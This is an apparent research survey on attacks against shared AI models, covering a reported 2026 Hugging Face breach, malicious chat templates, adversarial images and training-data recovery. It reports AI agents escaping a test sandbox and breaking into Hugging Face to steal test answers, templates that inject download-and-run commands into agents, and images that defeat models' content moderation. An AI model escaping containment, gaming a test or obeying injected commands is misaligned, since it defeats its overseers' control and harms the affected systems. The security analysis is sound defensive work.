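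Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that month on the hub itself. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the servers that process uploads by exploiting two weaknesses, one in custom loading code for datasets and one in the way the server handled templates in a dataset's settings. The intruder then stole passwords and keys, moved into several internal systems, and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. It fixed both weaknesses and replaced the stolen keys.

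Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) didn't name a culprit either. The Indian Express repeated the company's two guesses, a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly published model that had none.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own. It had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. OpenAI's preliminary explanation was that they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test.

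*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July. The attack is strong evidence that a dataset can be dangerous to a computer that processes it, even if nobody trains a model on it. It provides little evidence of how often criminals use malicious datasets.

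### The November scan

Düzgün searched Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the following day. Two of them contained a Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Loading a model didn't start the program, but an altered chat template made the model begin its answers with a command that would. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, stresses that chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command.

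The other three models had templates aimed at agents that can operate a computer. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted an instruction for the agent to download and run a script, so the attack could work without the user's help. Düzgün could not recover the script, and what it did is unknown. Fogel and colleagues had described this method to Hugging Face 17 months earlier.

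The number of downloads again overstates the harm. One person can download a model several times, and many of the early copies of the two Windows models couldn't start the malware. The attacker uploaded these models on 14 and 16 November but didn't alter their templates until the 26th, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* (2026), a copy of a Japanese news report. Anyone who downloaded a model before the 26th and never updated it had the malicious program on disk but no command to run it.

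黃 (2026) reports in the Hong Kong news article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the files were clean at first, but Düzgün, who examined them, says that they contained malware from the start. Düzgün listed all five models as still online on 27 November. 黃 says that Hugging Face had removed them all by 29 November, by which time they had been downloaded 2,807 times. Hugging Face therefore most likely removed them on the 28th or 29th, though this date depends on a single news report.

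The findings come from one researcher, who was also promoting his own scanning tool, and the press accounts add little independent evidence. If Hugging Face did remove the models, it presumably found the report credible. The total of five covers only GGUF files with the kinds of tampering his tool can detect, so it isn't a count of all the malware on the hub.

### How well hub scanning works

Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for dangerous code in pickle files. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories. Nguyen and colleagues used Protect AI's database.

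These scanners catch some real malware. On 5 May 2026, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* described a model that read sensitive files and contacted an outside server when she loaded it in a controlled test. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it, and developers often miss or ignore warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face's site.

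The scanners have also missed attacks of a kind they were built to find. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (February 2025) reported two pickle models that gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's pickle scanner had not flagged them, and they appear to have been online for more than eight months. They looked more like a trial of a new method than a campaign against users. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

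Outsiders discovered most of the later cases too. Ali (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reported a malicious file posing as a well-known language model. The file had been uploaded three days earlier and had 108 downloads. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter, Bitdefender the Android malware, and Düzgün the altered templates. Hugging Face detected the July breach itself, but it did so with a system that looks for unusual activity on its servers, not by scanning the dataset.

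This record probably makes the scanners look worse than they are. Security companies publish reports about malicious files that a hub has missed, while files that the hub catches on the first day seldom make the news. Without a count of both, nobody can calculate what share of malicious files the scanners catch. But scanners built to inspect pickle files don't check chat templates for malicious wording, and they can't stop a user from following instructions on a repository's page.

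### Why the known cases are malware

None of the reports on these incidents describes a trojan in a model's weights. Protect AI's database has a category called "backdoor", but it refers to changes in a model's architecture. Unlike such a trojan, malware needs no trigger, and the passwords it steals are worth money immediately.

Malware is also much easier to discover than a trojan. It leaves a program that investigators can take apart and often connects to a server they can trace. None of the hub scans that Fogel and colleagues list is designed to detect trojans in a model's weights, so a model with a trojan could pass all of them.

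Chat templates further reduce attackers' need for trojans, because a template can produce similar behaviour without any training. However, anyone who opens a template can read it, so if hubs start to check templates properly, attackers will have more reason to put trojans in the weights.

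## Adversarial examples made with a shared model

Unlike trojans and altered chat templates, adversarial examples don't require the attacker to tamper with a model. But a shared model makes them much easier to produce, and a picture altered to fool one model often fools others, including commercial models whose weights are secret.

### The attacker's objective

Let f be a model, x a picture with the correct label y, and δ the change that the attacker adds to the picture. The attacker looks for the δ that

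maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where L is the loss and i runs over all the colour values in the picture. The limit ε keeps the altered picture looking much like the original. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Recent studies often set ε to 16/255, which lets every value move by up to 16 steps, or about 6% of the range.

This attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the answer and minimises the loss for it instead, under the same limit. Targeted attacks are harder. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that succeeded on open models 92.1% of the time when any wrong description counted and 63.3% when the model had to describe a picture the attacker had chosen.

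Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the loss changes with colour value i. For a small δ, the loss changes by about Σ δᵢgᵢ, which is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ), which raises the loss by about ε Σ |gᵢ|

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even very small gradients add up. The gradients change as the picture changes, so attackers usually take a few hundred small steps, recalculate the gradients after each one, and trim any value that exceeds the limit.

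### Why an attack on one model works on another

An attacker without the victim's weights can calculate the gradients on a surrogate and hope that the result transfers. Write sᵢ for the surrogate's gradients and vᵢ for the victim's. A full step calculated on the surrogate changes the victim's loss by about

ε Σ sign(sᵢ) vᵢ

If the shared model's gradients were unrelated to the victim's, the effects of the individual input changes on the victim's loss would mostly cancel, but even weak agreement is enough to raise it. If all the victim's gradients were the same size and 55% of their signs matched the shared model's, the loss would rise by a tenth of what an attacker with the victim's weights could achieve.

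The usual explanation for this agreement is that models trained on similar data for similar purposes rely on similar patterns. The more an attack exploits quirks of the surrogate, the less well it transfers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) similarly argues that a gradient direction with a large component specific to the surrogate can work on the surrogate but be unreliable on other models.

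Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found good evidence of this kind of overfitting. They altered pictures so that open encoders gave them the features of a different, target picture. Matching the whole pictures at every step brought the features closest together on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the victims. Matching a random crop of the altered picture at each step gave a worse fit but transferred far better, because a change that has to work for many different crops can't depend much on the details of one calculation.

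Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared models' features directly by running 1,000 captioned photographs through several models and measuring whether the models placed the same photographs close together. The surrogates' features resembled the victims' across several of the later layers, and the closest match was not always at the last layer, which most earlier attacks had used. Their attack transferred better when it used all of these layers. They caution that similar features do not guarantee a successful attack on an untested model.

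The changes the attack makes to the picture also support the idea of shared patterns. Li and colleagues report that failed changes look like uniform noise. When Nie and colleagues amplified their own successful changes, they could see the contours of objects from the target picture. The attacker seems to add a faint version of the target that many models detect but people overlook.

Sometimes the explanation is simpler, because the two models share a component. CLIP is a family of openly published encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar features. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the vision-language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, use the same CLIP encoder. An attacker who downloads that encoder has an exact copy of part of the target model.

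### Copying another picture's features

Suppose a developer builds a private classifier h on a public encoder g, so that the whole model is F(x) = h(g(x)). The attacker chooses a target picture t that gets the answer they want, and looks for a δ within the limit that brings g(x + δ) as close as possible to g(t). If the match is exact,

g(x + δ) = g(t)

F(x + δ) = h(g(x + δ)) = h(g(t)) = F(t)

The second line holds for any h, so the attacker doesn't need the developer's weights, training data or list of classes. (Clean-label feature collision uses the same kind of match, but to poison a training picture.)

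In practice the match is only approximate. If the classifier's scores change by at most K for each unit of change in the features, then the scores for the altered picture and for t differ by at most K‖g(x + δ) − g(t)‖. The attack is certain to work when this bound is less than half the gap between the scores of t's top two classes. It is therefore easiest when the classifier recognises the target picture with confidence.

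Fine-tuning replaces g with a new encoder g′, which the attacker doesn't have. The distance that matters is now limited by

‖g′(x + δ) − g′(t)‖ ≤ ‖g′(x + δ) − g(x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x + δ) − g(t)‖ + ‖g(t) − g′(t)‖

The middle term is the gap that the attacker made small. The other two are how far fine-tuning has moved the features of the altered picture and of the target. Light fine-tuning moves both only a little, so the attack should survive. Heavy fine-tuning can break the attack if it moves the two pictures' features apart, but not if it moves them the same way. A developer can't tell which has happened without testing.

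### Attacks on face recognition, 2018–2020

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, showed that it is practical to attack image classifiers through the public pretrained model they were built from. Their attacker had that model and a picture of the target, and knew how many of the model's layers the developer had copied. The attacker altered a source picture until its features at the last copied layer resembled the target's. They also found ways to work out which public model a classifier came from, which developers don't always disclose.

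The poster *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep* (2018) tested an attack of this kind on a face-recognition model built from the public model VGG-Face. The new model recognised 65 celebrities with 98.55% accuracy. According to the poster, the attacker doesn't have to query the victim repeatedly while preparing the picture, so the operator has no unusual traffic to notice.

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed the need for a target picture. Somebody trying to get past a face or voice login may have no picture or recording of anyone enrolled in it. Their attacker instead searches for an input that makes one feature, i, extremely large and leaves all the others at zero. If a is the size of that feature and W₁ᵢ and W₂ᵢ are the weights that connect it to two classes, the classifier's probabilities for those classes have the ratio

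P(1) / P(2) = exp((W₁ᵢ − W₂ᵢ) a)

Rezaei and Liu aimed for a = 1,000. At that value, a difference of 0.01 between two classes' weights makes one class about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The attacker doesn't know which person each feature favours, but a login system may let in anyone it recognises.

They also built their test systems on VGG-Face, retraining only the last layer. With five people enrolled, 87.8% of the crafted images made the system recognise one of them with more than 99% confidence, and with 20 people, 79.2% did. One attempt was usually enough, so limiting login attempts would have helped little. Impersonating every enrolled person took an average of 48 images for five people and 413 for 20. For comparison, an attack that relied only on querying the five-person system needed over a million queries and worked 76.1% of the time.

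Even without crafted images, these systems accepted 12.6% of random strangers' faces with the same confidence, because the classifier had no way to answer "none of these people". After the researchers added that answer, the system rejected all the strangers but still accepted 78.2% of the crafted images. The most protective version they tried still accepted 41.4% of them, and its accuracy fell to 87.7%. The crafted images had no ε limit, could start from a blank picture and didn't have to look like a face, so the attack suits an unattended login much better than a guarded one.

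A simple limit on feature size stops most of these attacks. The largest feature that Rezaei and Liu saw in a real face was 47, far below 1,000. When they limited the features of their crafted images to 50, the success rate dropped to 0.0007%. A limit that tight could reject some genuine users. It would also do much less against Wang and colleagues' attack, which copies the features of a real picture, so their sizes are normal.

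Other researchers attacked general image classifiers without knowing their classes. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used only the victim's encoder and reduced the accuracy of a small classifier by more than 40%.

Retraining more layers weakened Rezaei and Liu's attack but did not stop it. The retraining also made the classifier less accurate, because there were few training pictures. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, cite later work in which adversarial examples made with only the pretrained model fooled models whose developers had fine-tuned every layer. Fine-tuning may therefore not be enough to stop these attacks.

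### Attacks on closed commercial models

The makers of commercial vision-language models usually don't publish their image encoders, so an attacker can't match features exactly. In 2025 Li and colleagues showed that matching them on open encoders often worked. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, an ε of 16/255 and 300 steps. They altered 100 pictures, each towards a different target, and asked the victim model to describe the altered picture and the target. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

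| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% |
| o1 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% |

The attack prepared its pictures without querying the victim models. Using one surrogate instead of three cut its success by about 40%. With ε at 8/255, success fell to 82% on GPT-4o and to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. In the rating instructions that Nie and colleagues used a year later, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions share a general theme but otherwise differ. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each target picture, and GPT-4o's description matched all of them in only 13% of cases. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) repeated Li and colleagues' attack with a threshold of 0.9 and measured a success rate of 4.7%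 on GPT-4o. A newer attack in the same paper reached 11.2%. An attacker can therefore quite easily make a model describe the wrong kind of scene, but can seldom control the details.

Nie and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 with 1,000 pairs of pictures and a threshold of 0.5. They used the same three surrogates as Li and colleagues but matched the features of many late layers. They also randomly switched off parts of the surrogates during the search so that the change would not rely on any one part. They ran the older attack for comparison.

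| Model | Li and colleagues' attack | Nie and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
| Average of all ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% |

Some of these models, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, but the attack did not use those weights. Preparing one picture took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

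The second test was stricter, so the older attack's drop from 95% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 doesn't prove that OpenAI's models became more robust. Despite the stricter test, the same attack did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than it had on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two tests also used different pictures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that newer models are safer by default.

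The most recent results cover the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. An attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) had an average success rate of 66.7% across five such models, compared with about 45% for the best earlier attack in the same test. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows individual pictures that fooled GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5. All three models described the panda in one picture as a dog.

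The same method can also get banned pictures past a moderation system. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% before and 1.0% after. The models described some violent pictures as ordinary scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

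Letting a model reason for longer before it answers does not reliably protect it against adversarial examples. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of Nie and colleagues' attack rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at a high reasoning setting. Li and colleagues, who had earlier found similar results with o1, suggested that reasoning fails to help because it happens in text, when the error is already in the features the model receives from the picture.

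Models' descriptions of some altered pictures hint at the alteration. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine so that models would describe it as geese, many models described the birds together with a colourful dock or boat, and one called the picture a surreal composite. An operator might be able to treat such descriptions as a warning. All these tests, however, sent the altered file straight to the model. An attacker who had to print the picture and have it photographed would probably have less success, because the camera would blur or recolour the small changes.

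### Adversarial training and shared encoders

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. In place of the ordinary loss, the training program minimises the loss on the worst change it can find for each example:

minimise over w: average of [ maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

If the search for each δ takes ten steps, adversarial training requires about eleven gradient calculations per weight update instead of one. The protection is strongest against the kind of change used in training, so a model trained with one ε may fail at a larger one.

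Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some faint textures help the model tell classes apart but are small enough for an attacker to rewrite within the limit. In a medical scan, such a texture might be an early sign of disease. Adversarial training makes the model rely less on these textures, so it becomes harder to attack but loses some useful information.

An upstream developer could pay this cost once and share the resulting encoder. Whether downstream models inherit its robustness depends on what their developers do with it. Suppose that no change within the limit can move the encoder's features by more than r:

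‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ r

Suppose also that a downstream developer freezes the encoder and adds a last layer with weights v₁ and v₂ for two classes. The difference between the two scores can then change by at most

‖v₁ − v₂‖ r

If one class leads the other by more than this, no attack within the limit can reverse their order. The developer gets this protection without any adversarial training of their own. The same r limits feature matching:

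‖g(x + δ) − g(t)‖ ≥ ‖g(x) − g(t)‖ − r

If r is small compared with the distance between the two pictures, even an attacker who has the encoder's weights can't make the pictures' features similar, so a robust encoder doesn't have to be kept secret.

Both results assume that r is known, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't prove a value for it. It only shows that the attacks used in training and testing failed to move the features far. An encoder that is robust on web photographs may be much less robust on X-rays. If the downstream developer fine-tunes the encoder on clean pictures, it may also lose robustness, because the new loss doesn't reward it. Freezing the encoder preserves its robustness but also preserves any trojan in it, so developers who freeze an encoder for safety need to trust whoever made it.

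These calculations show what a robust encoder could achieve, but not how well such an encoder would protect a large commercial model. Nie and colleagues don't report whether any of their 24 victim models had been adversarially trained.

### Varied and private encoders

A developer can also try to make their model's encoder differ from any the attacker has. Wang and colleagues proposed changing the downstream model so that its internal features are further from those of the public one. In the fine-tuning inequality, this increases the two terms that the attacker can't control. They report that this defense stopped their attacks and made the original model harder to identify. Their attacks relied on a single pretrained model, but the newer attacks combine several surrogates to find input changes that don't depend on any one encoder.

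Results on open vision-language models suggest that using a different encoder is only a weak defence against the newer attacks. Nie and colleagues' attack, which used only CLIP surrogates, succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA 1.6 and 90.4% of the time on InternVL 3.5, which uses InternVL's own encoder. The five-point gap is small, but it doesn't isolate the encoder's effect because the two models differ in other ways too.

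A private encoder makes some attacks harder. *ADVEDM* (2025) studies attacks on vision-language models that control robots, in which the attacker changes particular objects in the scene and leaves the rest alone. When the attacker had no knowledge of the victim model rather than partial knowledge, the success rates of the paper's two methods fell by about 20% and 30%. Precise changes to a model's answer apparently depend more on the details of its encoder than crude changes of subject do.

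A developer could instead combine several encoders, so that an attacker has to fool them all, but the surrogate experiments suggest this would help less than it seems. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 60.0% of the time on average with one surrogate and 81.4% with three. Evidently, one change can fool several encoders at once, and a change that does so is more likely to fool another. Encoders trained in the same way on similar data would probably add little protection.

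### What withholding the weights prevents

Keeping a model's weights private stops an attacker from calculating its gradients, matching its features exactly and testing millions of altered pictures without being noticed. The operator can also replace a private model that turns out to be vulnerable, whereas a hub can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

None of this prevents transfer from public encoders, where the attacker doesn't need to query the target model until the picture is finished. At an ε of 16/255, the best published attacks fool current closed models more than half the time, by the researchers' own measures of success. The maker of a closed model also can't solve the problem by persuading other developers to withhold their models, because CLIP and similar encoders are already public.

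For the three hospitals, the choice matters more, but keeping the X-ray model private may not be enough to stop a false insurance claim. If they froze the university's encoder, the claimant can still alter a healthy scan so that its features match those of a real collapsed lung. Privacy would help most if the hospitals had fine-tuned the encoder heavily, because the claimant would then have to rely on a surrogate and would have few chances to check the result. A radiologist who looked at the altered scan would probably see a healthy lung, so the fraud works best where nobody checks the model's answer.

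## Recovering training data from a released model

When the three hospitals publish their X-ray model, they release the weights but not the scans. The weights still depend on the scans, so anyone who downloads the model can try to recover the scans from the weights.

Training-data extraction would give an attacker a patient's scan, while model inversion would give only a picture typical of a class. With membership inference, an attacker who already has a scan can learn whether the model was trained on it. If all the training scans came from a cancer clinic, learning that it was would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

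*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) treats membership inference and the extraction of a secret as the same guessing game. Somebody trains a model on a dataset plus one hidden item, and the attacker has to pick that item from a list of possibilities. The list has two entries for membership inference ("this record" and "nothing") and a million for a six-digit number in a text. Model inversion fits the game poorly because it may have no single right answer, and researchers still disagree about how to score it.

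### From a drug dose to a face

The earliest model inversion attack recovered a gene, not a picture. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, from a patient's age, height, medical history and genes. Their attacker has the model and knows a patient's dose and some background facts. The attacker tries every combination x of the unknown attributes and gives each possible genotype g the score

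score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) ∏ pᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum runs over all combinations that include g and agree with the known facts. The product measures how common the combination is in the population, and π measures how well the model's prediction f(x) fits the patient's real dose y.

The attacker guessed one gene correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% without the model. However, the attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. Most of the gain came from the gene's effect on the dose, which holds for anyone who takes the drug. The model could therefore reduce the privacy of patients whose records were not used to train it.

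In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, extended the idea to models that report how confident they are, including face-recognition models. For pictures, the attacker can't try every possibility and has to search with gradients instead. Bayes' rule shows what to search for. The probability of a picture x given a class y satisfies

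log P(x | y) = log P(y | x) + log P(x) − log P(y)

The last term is the same for every picture, so the attacker looks for

x* = argmax over x of [ log P(y | x) + λ log P(x) ]

The first term is the model's confidence that x belongs to the class. The second measures how plausible x is as a picture, and λ sets its weight. Without the second term, the search tends to end in a meaningless pattern that the model labels with complete confidence. The 2015 attack produced blurry faces from small networks and did worse on more complex ones.

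Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, supplied the missing plausibility with an image generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. They trained it on public photographs of people who weren't in the private dataset. A second network, D, learned to score how real a picture looked. The attacker then searches for the z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log P(y | G(z))

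Every candidate now looks like a face, and the search only has to find the right one.

The attack targeted three face-recognition models trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and a separate face-recognition model checked the results. Against the best of the three, the checking model identified the right person from 46% of the reconstructions, compared with none for the older method. A generator used without the private model also scored zero, so the information about identity must have come from the private model. When the attacker already had a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out, the success rate rose to 82%, but the generator alone reached 34% because the visible part of a face reveals a lot about the person's identity.

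Zhang and colleagues also proved, under their own definitions, that a model that relies more on a sensitive feature to make good predictions reveals more about that feature to an attacker. A developer can't easily remove this kind of leak without making the model's predictions worse.

### A real person or a typical member of the class

By 2025, some studies of inversion attacks reported success rates above 90%. Nearly all of them measured success with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that such a classifier is easy to fool. If the target model assigns a person's label to a reconstruction that looks nothing like them, the reconstruction is a kind of adversarial example. Adversarial examples transfer between similar models, so the second classifier can make the same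 mistake.

Researchers showed a standard judge reconstructions that did not resemble the target person, and it accepted 89.0% of them as matches. It accepted 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers. The researchers then re-scored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general vision-language model, by asking it whether a reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs.

| Attack | Pictures used to train the generator | Standard score | Gemini's score |
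|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | Photographs from another collection (FFHQ) | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | Photographs from another collection (FFHQ) | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | Faces in works of art (MetFaces) | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | Photographs from the collection under attack (CelebA) | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA | Photographs from the collection under attack (CelebA) | 90.1% | 79.9% |

No setup reached 80% on the new score. On pairs of real photographs, Gemini wrongly matched two different people 4.4% of the time, so a score of 1.6% is no evidence that an attack worked. The attacks did best when the generator was trained on photographs very similar to the private ones, and a real attacker may not have such photographs.

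A year later, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that tests of defences can also err in the other direction, by understating leakage. Researchers usually test a defence by running a published attack with its original settings, even when the defence works by disrupting those settings. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and made its search steps ten times larger. On one set of faces, the measured leakage rose by a factor of between 1.16 and 6.59. The attack's score against one well-regarded defence rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

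Both criticisms can be right. The standard judge accepts many pictures that don't resemble the victim, and the standard attack misses information that a more patient attacker would find. Smith and colleagues also scored their pictures with classifiers trained to recognise the same people, so their higher figures don't answer Ho and colleagues' objection. Smith's group did add a second, adversarially trained judge, which should rely more on features that people can see. For one target model, the same pictures scored 43.0% with the ordinary judge and 90.1% with the new one. A single figure for inversion success therefore means little unless the report also says who or what judged the pictures.

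The same experiments suggest that adversarial training, which helps a shared encoder resist altered pictures, also makes training data easier to recover. A formula fitted to three older defences predicts leakage from a model's accuracy and its resistance to adversarial examples. It did badly on newer defences under the standard test (a pseudo-R² of 0.317, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the fit improved to 0.740 with the stronger attacks and the new judge. Models that resist adversarial examples seem to depend on visible features such as the shape of a face, which an inversion attack can recover. The evidence is a correlation across 13 kinds of face model, so it may not extend to X-rays.

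It matters whether a reconstructed face fools face-recognition systems, as well as whether it looks like the victim to people. *DiffMI* (2025) scores reconstructions with systems that played no part in the attack, on the grounds that a picture accepted by several systems could be used to impersonate the victim, who can't change their face. This is the right test when the attacker wants to get past a face login.

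The hospitals' model has only two classes, healthy and collapsed, and neither represents a person. To learn about a patient, an attacker would have to recover an individual scan. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, found that even the most advanced attack produced no match for many individual training pictures. Zhang and colleagues reported that their attack on a chest X-ray model produced an image of the right disease 71% of the time, against 14% for the older method, which is what random guessing would give. The model's seven classes were all diseases, so this result doesn't show that the attack exposed any patient.

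### Inverting a private model through its public parent

Suppose the hospitals had kept their model private and let nobody query it. *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could still reconstruct pictures fed into such a model, using the public model it was built on. To reconstruct a picture, the attacker needs the probabilities the private model gave each class for that picture, which might come from a leaked log. The attacker also has fewer than ten example pictures for each class, and knows which public model the developer used and how.

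Their first method has three steps.

1. The attacker trains a network G to turn the public model's features back into pictures, using data like that on which the public model was trained.
2. The attacker builds a stand-in for the private model, A, by giving the public model a new last layer with the right number of classes. A converter, I, learns to turn A's short output back into the public model's full list of features. A and I train together.
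3. The attacker feeds the stolen output S(x) through the converter and then through G, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = G(I(S(x))).

The second step is the weak point because the training procedure rewards A and I for working well together but does not force A's outputs to mean the same as the private model's. In a second method, the attacker avoids this problem by expanding the few labelled examples with altered and mixed copies, training A on them as a real classifier, and then training a network to invert A. This method also removes the need for data like the public model's.

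Ye and colleagues tested both methods on a private face model covering 100 people, which was built from a public model covering 426. The reconstruction error was 0.857 for the first method and 0.872 for the second, compared with 0.834 for an attacker who could query the private model freely. They describe the reconstructed faces as recognisable, but they had no independent judges. The first method failed on handwritten digits when the public model had been trained on pictures of clothing, which share few features with digits.

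The paper's motivating example is a small hospital that builds an X-ray model on a public one, but the results suggest that such a model is a poor target. X-rays look very different from the web pictures used to train the encoder. Reconstructions also got worse as the number of classes fell, because a shorter output carries less information about the picture. A model with two classes gives two probabilities that add up to one, so its output amounts to a single number, which is too little to rebuild a patient's scan. The attack is a greater threat to models with many classes. Their developers can withhold all but the highest probabilities, but decent protection for the 100-person model would have required showing fewer than ten.

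### Text that language models repeat

A language model can leak a training record more directly, by writing it out. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it continues with the next 50. With open weights, the tester doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the passage. The chance that it would do so is

p = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | t₁ … t₄₉)

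where every factor also depends on the opening passage, and the tester can read each one from the model. If every factor were 98.6%, p would be about one half, and an attacker would need about two attempts on average. If p were one in a thousand, the model would still contain the passage in a form that a patient attacker could get out.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. Most of the books tested had not been memorised, even by the largest models.

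Withholding the weights doesn't prevent extraction. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around Claude's safeguards. The operator of a closed model can at least refuse or block such requests, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

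How easily a model reproduces famous novels is a poor guide to how easily private records can be recovered from it. Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text they see once, and copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the web. A patient's letter that appears once among trillions of tokens is much safer. The risk is higher when a hospital fine-tunes a model on a few thousand letters and trains on each one several times.

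Membership inference is also hard against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how often an attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing would score 0.5, and their attacks scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

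Inversion attacks can also recover training images from models that combine language and vision. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), people judged between 53% and 61% of the reconstructions to match the private pictures. The paper also shows celebrity likenesses reconstructed from LLaVA-v1.6-7B, an open model, but these are selected examples, and it gives no success rate for them. Celebrities appear in many datasets, so a likeness doesn't prove which dataset it came from.

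### Poison that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add data before training, as well as study the finished model, can make the model leak somebody else's records. *Truth Serum* explains this with a simple classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours in the training data.

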